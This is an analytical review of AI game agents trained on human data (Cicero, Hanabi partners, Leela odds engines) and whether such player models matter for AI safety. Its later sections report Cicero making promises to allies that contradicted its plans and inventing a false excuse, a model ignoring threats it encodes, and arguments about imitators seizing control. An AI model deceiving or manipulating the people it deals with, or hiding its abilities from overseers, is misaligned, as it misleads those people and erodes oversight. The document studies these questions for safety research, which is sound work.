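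The link between conversation and planning is the anchor policy, which in Cicero depends on the messages as well as the board. Suppose France promises to stay out of a province, and people who make such promises keep them 80% of the time. The anchor then gives an attack a probability of 0.2. If attacking would bring France an extra reward of 1, the piKL formula with λ = 1 raises that to

0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) = 0.40

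The planner therefore accounts for both the promise and the incentive to break it. A network that only imitated people might rely too heavily on the promise, while a planner without the anchor would ignore it.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results show that Cicero played well, but not that it was better than the best people. They also can't show how much of its success came from planning and how much from negotiation. Researchers disagree about how honest its messages were.

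### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colors, and the team must play the cards of each color in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular color or number. The team earns a point for each card played correctly, up to 25, but loses all its points if it makes three mistakes.

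Players start with only eight hint tokens, so good players have to convey more than the literal content of a hint. They may agree, for example, that a hint about one card is also a request to play it. Programs can learn codes that no person would immediately understand. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Swapping the colors would give another code that works just as well, and five colors can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways. Self-play agents can average more than 24 points with copies of themselves and still do badly with anyone else.

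Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 236,000 human games of Hanabi and used it as the reference policy for piKL, which penalizes an agent for departing from that policy. They had each version of the agent play with a copy of itself. The values of λ, the weight on the penalty, are larger than in Diplomacy because rewards in Hanabi run up to 25 points.

| Agent | Human moves matched | Average score with its copy |
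|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| piKL, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| piKL, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search with no anchor | 25.3% | 20.2 |

The network alone scored low partly because it sampled its moves, so it sometimes made unlikely blunders, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. When it always chose its most probable move, it averaged 19.7. Search corrected many of the blunders, and the anchor preserved the human way of giving hints. Search without the anchor scored lower than the two anchored versions, probably because each copy planned as if its partner were playing the human policy, which it wasn't.

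### A Hanabi partner trained on human games

An agent that scores well with a copy of itself may not score well with a person. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used three steps to build an agent that plays with human partners.

They first used piKL with several values of λ to generate new games, and trained a network on them to represent players of different skill. This corrects for plain imitation's tendency to produce a player weaker than the people it copies. They then trained a second network to be a good partner for the first, with a small penalty for departing from human play. Without the penalty, the second network might discover odd moves that steer its simulated partner toward better play but would confuse a person. Finally, the agent searches ahead during the game to catch serious mistakes in situations its training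 didn't cover.

In the first trial, 56 volunteers each played one game with this agent, one with a simpler agent and one with a human expert they didn't know. The simpler agent had trained to play well with a plain imitation network. To hide which players were programs, both agents paused before moving, and they paused longer when several moves looked about equally good.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the three-step agent |
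|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent was a better partner than the human experts. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if one treats the two scores as independent. The overall average also doesn't show that two human experts who had never played together did much better than an expert with either agent, probably because experts share well-known conventions. The agents had learned from a website where experts seldom play, so their model of human players may not describe experts well.

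In a second trial, experts played repeatedly with the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the three-step agent and 21.2 with the simpler one (p = 0.097), and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively (p = 0.058). Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Learning to cooperate without human games

Other researchers try to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming. *Other-play* does this by randomly swapping equivalent features of the game, such as colors, during training. One partner's red may be the other's blue, so a secret code based on red stops working.

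A game with three buttons illustrates other-play. Two partners earn 1 point if they press the same one of two identical buttons, and 0.9 if they both press a third button that looks different. Self-play settles on one of the identical buttons. Other-play randomly swaps those two, so pressing one of them matches the partner only half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The agent learns to press the third button, which a sensible stranger might also choose. But developers have to specify which features are interchangeable. The method also can't settle which convention to use when the options aren't symmetric, such as whether a hint refers to the newest card or the oldest.

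*Off-belief learning* develops the meaning of hints in stages. The first agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint about red cards reveals only which cards are red. The next agent interprets past moves as if the first agent had made them. A hint can now suggest that a card is worth playing, because the first agent would have had a reason to give that hint. Each stage adds meanings that follow from the previous one, so the agents are unlikely to develop secret codes.

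Developers can also tell an agent in ordinary language what strategy to follow. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi agents trained this way. People coordinated with these agents much more effectively when they knew the instructions.

### A common test with simulated people

Earlier studies of Hanabi agents tested them with different partners, which made the results hard to compare. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test with standard partners. To make these partners, the researchers trained networks to imitate players in more than 100,000 two-player games from the site hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy. Self-play nearly eliminated scores of zero, which had occurred in 11% to 18% of the imitation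 networks' two-player games, but it lowered accuracy at predicting human moves by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Anyone who enters the challenge gets 1,000 games with these simulated people. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the networks private and have released only 1,858 of the two-player games for training, to encourage methods that need little human data. The table lists each agent's average score with the simulated people and its cross-entropy loss when predicting real players' moves (lower is better).

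| Agent | Human games used | Average score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner for an imitation network | full collection | 22.6 | 5.00 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Partner for an imitation network | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Other-play | none | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Imitation network alone | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |

An agent trained by off-belief learning beat every method that was limited to the small set of human games. So a program can cooperate fairly well with human-like partners in Hanabi without learning from any human games. Predicting people is also a different ability from cooperating with them, since the imitation network was the best predictor in the table but by far the worst partner. It played badly in situations its few training games hadn't covered. With the full collection of games, however, training an agent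 to play with a human-like partner gave the best result.

Hu and colleagues had reported that methods without human data scored only about 16 points when paired with a plain imitation network. The higher score in the newer test may be partly due to its more robust partners, which are less likely to play badly after an unfamiliar move. The simulated people are also all based on players who use one community's conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the simulated people with real people in live games.

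They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, without Hanabi-specific training. It averaged 5.4 points in two-player games. Adding a description of the players' conventions to its instructions raised the average to 9.9, still a low score. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### Human partners who want something else

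*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a trial in which 25 people played Overcooked in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi, an agent trained with a varied set of artificial conventions, did better with these people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). Carroll and colleagues had raised the objection to their own study that training with a human model might help only by exposing an agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but CoMeDi's success suggests that variety can provide much of the benefit, at least in a small kitchen with few sensible plans.

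Training an agent with partners that use different methods doesn't prepare it for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with many self-play partners added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners had all tried to maximize the score, so none had shown it such a preference. The study adds training partners with a range of likes and dislikes, even ones that lower the score. Developers can invent these preferences without using human games, but they have to guess which ones real people are likely to have.

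## Whether a model of players is a model of humans that matters for safety

*Thoughts on Human Models* defines human models broadly enough to include player models, but a system can fit that definition without endangering the people who supervise it.

### Four criteria

Going by these arguments, there are four things to look for. The first is *information*, whether a network's weights contain facts about people that don't follow from the rules of the game. The second is *use against people*, whether the system uses those facts to manipulate them, which is the concern behind Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that modeling is close to manipulation. The third is *transfer*, whether the model works outside the game. A system can mislead the reviewers of a transit design only if it has some information about how they judge such designs, and a model that works only on a chessboard provides none. The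 fourth is *oversight*, whether someone inspecting the system could tell a legitimate use of the model from a harmful one. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant cares most about this kind of closeness to manipulation, where the two uses are hard to tell apart.

Networks trained on human games contain information about people, including their typical mistakes and, as skill probes suggest, their playing strength. But a printed table of how often people choose each opening also contains information about people, and nobody would consider it dangerous. Whether player models matter for safety therefore depends mostly on the other three criteria.

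### Engines that plan for human mistakes

A program with a model of its opponent can choose moves that are theoretically bad but work against that opponent. Salamone's *Best Antimaia Games* describes a program called Antimaia, which combines Stockfish's evaluations with the predictions of Maia 1900, a network trained on players rated about 1900. Antimaia played 200 games against Maia 1900, as did ordinary Stockfish looking ten half-moves ahead. Both won every game, but Antimaia needed an average of 37 half-moves as White and 43 as Black, compared with 70 and 67 for Stockfish. In one game Antimaia offered a pawn as bait and waited two moves until Maia took it and lost its queen.

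Antimaia had an exact copy of its opponent, which no program has of a person. Better evidence comes from *odds chess*, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. A program that starts without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does. If it chooses moves by assuming perfect replies, it has no basis for preferring a trap to a solid move, even though the trap may be its best chance against a person.

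Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which brings the rating difference between the players into the search (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). Volunteers then trained networks for odds games. In the forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, says that the testers and trainers first used human-like opponents such as Maia 1900 and later made their own. One of the trainers explains there that Leela always plays the side with the missing piece and the human-like network plays the other. The new network therefore learns to predict strong play for one side and human play for the other, which lets the search look for moves that people are likely to miss.

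Ordinary search tends to undo this. As it explores the opponent's replies, it finds the best one and then evaluates the position as if the opponent will play it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes this step. The program searches its own moves as usual, but after a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it freezes each reply's share of the visits. Later visits follow those shares, even if one of the replies turns out to be terrible.

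In the queen-trap position, suppose Black is considering whether to leave the pawn undefended, and the limit is ten visits. Six of them go to White's capture and four to the retreat. If Black's expected score is 0.9 after the capture and 0.3 after the retreat, Joshi's search values the bait at

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Ordinary search would keep shifting its visits to the retreat, and the value would fall toward 0.3.

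Joshi compared the two methods in games where Leela started without its queen against a fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of games Leela won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

Searching more than 800 positions made the ordinary version worse, although in normal chess more search makes a program stronger. This is good evidence that the handicapped program wins by predicting mistakes. Joshi reports that the new search added about 150 Elo points in online games against people.

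### Results against masters and grandmasters

The volunteers tested these programs against very strong players. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports a match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) covers games against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world. The other results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

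| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 of 18 |
| a knight | Nakamura | blitz | 14 of 16 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | blitz | 44.5 of 59 |
| a rook | players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 |
| its queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 of 34 |

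In the last of these contests, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that time limit, and Xiong was the only player who won more games than he lost. Komodo Dragon, another strong engine, had scored only 7 points out of 21 in three earlier matches against grandmasters at knight odds.

In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. People do better against the program with more time and practice. Kaufman estimates that the rook-odds program performs about 600 points worse when its opponents have 90 minutes than when they have three. A regular opponent who had played about 1,400 games wrote in the forum discussion that he had become much better at avoiding the program's stalemate tricks.

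These results don't show how much the human data contributed. The special networks were trained on odds games as well as on learning from human-like opponents. Joshi's search would predict mistakes even with a network trained entirely by self-play, because a shallow search is fallible too. The programs also model their opponents only crudely. Leela's search assumes every opponent is strong enough to score 50% despite the handicap, so it often allows an early draw against someone it could have beaten.

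Some programs deliberately avoid modeling their opponents. One is Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that Obscuro aims instead for a strategy that is sound against anyone. In one position, it may gamble on a tactic that wins at once at least half the time, even though a weak opponent would probably lose a quieter endgame anyway.

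A program that plays soundly can still mislead people. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), notes that Pluribus, a poker program that learned by self-play, bluffed human players into folding. Bluffing is part of sound poker. Removing all human data would take away a program's knowledge of people's particular weaknesses, but not its ability to mislead them.

### Whether Cicero deceived its allies

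The charge of deception is more serious when the program makes promises in English. The best-known case is Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that combines a language model with planning. Its developers at Meta wrote that they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" other players. Park and colleagues read its game records and concluded that both claims were false.

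"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions.

- Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
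- In another exchange, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a technical failure had taken it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta's *AI Gameplay* presents honesty as part of Cicero's strategy, in a section on "using honesty as a tactic". The developers trained Cicero on a subset of messages they had classified as truthful, and trained it to send messages that matched the actions it expected to take. In 2024, after *Patterns* published the paper by Park and colleagues, Meta told the New York Post that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a Futurism article reposted by Prophecy Update (2024). That reply makes the paper's charge of deception less important but does not rebut it.

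The dispute is partly about whether breaking a promise is dishonest. A player can make a sincere promise and break it two turns later because the situation has changed. The developers tried to train Cicero not to send messages that were false when sent, while Park and colleagues also count broken promises. The broken agreement about the troop-free zone meets the developers' narrower standard if Cicero's plan changed after it made the agreement. The North Sea case is harder to excuse, since Cicero had already made its plan with Germany when it made its promise to England. A check that compares a message with the next set of orders might miss this case, because the promise was about something that might happen later.

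The girlfriend story probably had nothing to do with planning. A language model trained on messages between people will sometimes produce the excuses people give, and this excuse would have been plausible coming from a human. It still gave the other player a false belief about who was playing.

The examples don't show how often Cicero deceived people. It sent about 5,200 messages over 40 games, and Park and colleagues don't give a rate of deception. Other research suggests that it was not especially good at deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concludes that Cicero wins most of its games but has not mastered persuasion. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and that other players' messages have little effect on it. Its strength comes from knowing which moves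 to make. People also lied to it more once they recognized that it was a program.

Park's description of Cicero as a "master of deception", quoted in Courthouse News, therefore goes further than the evidence. But the records show that Cicero, which was rewarded for winning and had a model of what other players expected, made promises that contradicted its plans even though its developers had tried to prevent this. That matters more for the manipulation argument than how skillfully it lied.

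### Transfer outside the game

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether a network trained only on game records can predict human choices outside games. The studies of Maia, Allie and Chess-GPT cover only chess, and those of Diplomacy and Hanabi agents cover only those games.

Player models may not transfer well even within chess. In team games designed by Hamade and colleagues, the best agent scored 66.5% when it had an exact model of the weak players, which were copies of one Maia engine. Its median score fell to 53.3% when they replaced the weak players with 23 networks that each imitated a particular person, and gave the agent only the general Maia engine closest in rating. The model of typical players was still useful with individuals, but much less so.

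They also tried a weakened version of Stockfish that played at the same level as the Maia engine but in a very different style. Agents trained to play with one of these partners lost when paired with the other. The agents had evidently learned about a particular kind of mistake, not about weak players in general. Tricking or helping a reviewer of transit designs differs from chess much more than one weak chess program differs from another.

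A network can learn to predict people across many tasks if it starts with knowledge of language. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote the experiments out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, further on these choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well on tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure.

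Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. On some of the tasks, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the standard psychological models did, so it must have been relying partly on patterns in the answers.

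A system that predicts people by a shortcut could still matter for safety, because it could be useful for manipulating them if the shortcut works in new situations. But Centaur's success is weak evidence about chess networks, which lack both of its sources of information about people. Centaur was built from Llama, which had already learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, and was then trained further on psychology experiments.

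### Telling help from exploitation

A chess coach and an opponent who sets traps can use the same player model. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies how a program should step in to help a chess player. It uses a network trained on human games to predict both the person's moves and the result to expect if the person plays on. Write V(s) for the person's expected score from position s. A helper that can choose among several positions should pick

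the s with the highest V(s)

and an opponent trying to exploit the same person should pick

the s with the lowest V(s).

If a player would score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 on average from three positions, the helper chooses the first and the opponent chooses the third. Both programs could use the same network to compute V. A mistaken minus sign would turn one program into the other, which is an example of what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by closeness in design space.

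Hamade and colleagues estimate that the choices of their best agent for the coin-toss games made the weak opponent's next move worse by 1.38 percentage points of winning chances. The same choices improved the next move of the agent's own partner, by 0.61 points if the weak opponent had moved in between and by 1.88 points if the strong opponent had. The researchers think the 0.61-point gain is smaller because the agent preferred to set a trap when the weak opponent was about to move.

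Anyone who reads this agent's code can see whose mistakes it is trying to cause. But Hamade and colleagues also trained a version of Leela by having it play the team games, and that version's aims and its knowledge of the weak players are mixed together in its weights. They identified its tricks by measuring the effects of its moves, not by looking inside the network. The trained version is much closer to the situation Garrabrant feared, where overseers can see that a system contains information about people but not what the information is for.

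Testing a system's behavior can also mislead, since *Playing Dumb* found that Maia-2 encodes threats that it ignores when given a low rating. Overseers may do better by examining the consequences of what a system proposes. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the part of Cicero that estimates rewards to flag Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive. It calculates what the proposer would gain, and what the other player would lose, if the proposal were a trick. This works because supply centers provide an agreed measure of who benefits, which someone deciding whether to trust a transit system design doesn't have.

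### The argument that imitation is safe

On a skeptical view, none of this is a reason to worry about networks like Maia. A chess predictor takes in a board and outputs move probabilities. Its input never includes an argument, a lie or a request, and it doesn't choose moves to achieve a goal.

Cohen and Hutter defend a more general version of this view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that even a very advanced system would probably not cause human extinction if it had learned only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow everyone to die if they had it. Training a system to imitate people well therefore discourages it from doing these things, which would make it a terrible imitation of a human.

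They then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting people very well may require decisions about what to pay attention to, and part of the network may come to make those decisions in pursuit of accuracy. Since most goals are easier to reach with more resources, this part might try to take control of the world to improve its predictions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would need some reason to expect its decisions to affect the world. During training, its decisions have only affected the computation that produces the next prediction, and a model in which they affect nothing else explains all of this experience. A model in which they also affect the outside world adds a connection that the part has never observed, so the part should favor the simpler model. The reply is even more convincing for a chess network, which doesn't need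 to model the outside world.

Another argument, from Paul Christiano, is that an advanced predictor might consider the possibility that its data come from intelligent beings in some other world, who imitate human behavior for a while and then insert well-timed "mistakes" that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the predictor could explain the same data more simply without those beings.

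Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns extinction and doesn't rule out lesser harms. People lie, flatter and exploit each other's weaknesses, and a good imitation of a person would sometimes do the same. Cicero's story about its girlfriend is a harmless example. Their argument also covers only systems that imitate. They say they worry about some other types of AI, and a program that uses an imitator to win is one of those other types.

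The odds-playing engines show how easily a developer can make that change. Maia on its own only predicts people's moves, but as a practice opponent it helped produce networks that beat grandmasters from lost positions. Carlson combined Maia-3 with a chess engine to predict elite players without changing any of Maia-3's 23 million parameters, and users can swap the engine without retraining anything. Someone who wanted to beat those players could combine the same parts differently.

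So a system that contains a harmless predictor may still be harmful. How much harm it could do depends on what its planner can affect, and a planner that can only move chess pieces can affect only the game.

The skeptical view also weakens as game records contain more information about players. Moves show which threats people overlook, while clock times and resignations show something about when they hesitate and give up. Diplomacy messages contain promises, threats and attempts to persuade, which come close to the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant feared. A model's initial weights matter too, and Allie's came from a language model. One can therefore reasonably consider Maia's player model harmless in itself and Cicero's a small example of the kind that worries safety researchers.

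### Experiments that could decide between the views

To test transfer, researchers could train two networks with the same architecture, one on human games and one on an equal number of self-play games. Most of the tools exist, because Monroe and colleagues have already trained one architecture on both kinds of game. The researchers would add a third network trained on games between programs weakened to match the range of playing strength in the human games. They would then freeze the weights of all three and train a small new output layer for each, using a limited number of examples of human choices in another task.

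The third network, trained on weakened programs, is needed because games by any fallible players might teach a network something about mistakes. Suppose that, after 1,000 examples, the average prediction loss is 0.90 bits for the self-play network, 0.85 for the one trained on weakened programs and 0.80 for the one trained on human games. Half of the 0.10-bit improvement from self-play to human games would then come from learning about fallible players of any kind, and half from learning about people.

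Choosing a task would be difficult because a chess network accepts only board positions as input. The four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues studied would be a natural first step. Choices between gambles, drawn as pieces on a grid, would be a harder test and closer to the safety question. If the human-trained network had no advantage even at four-in-a-row, the skeptical view would look very strong for networks of that size. An advantage with gambles would be much more surprising, and would suggest that the network had learned something from chess about how people weigh risks.

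Another experiment could measure how much human data helps a program exploit people. Leela's volunteers could train two odds networks, one against human-like opponents and one against weakened engines of equal strength, and assign them at random to people who challenge the program online. If the human data is worth 50 Elo points, the network trained against human-like opponents should score about 7 percentage points more in evenly matched games. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 600 games per network. Those games should be easy to collect, since the odds programs passed a million games in December 2025.

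Researchers could test oversight by training two agents from the same player model, rewarding one for helping weak players and the other for tricking them. Auditors would receive the weights and activations of both, but not the training code or the games, and would have to say which was which. The test should also include agents trained to help in most positions and exploit people in only a few. If auditors could reliably identify these agents, Garrabrant's pessimism about oversight would be too strong, at least for small networks. If they failed with a chess program, where researchers can measure the effect of every move, they would have little reason to expect success with a system that reasons about people in general.
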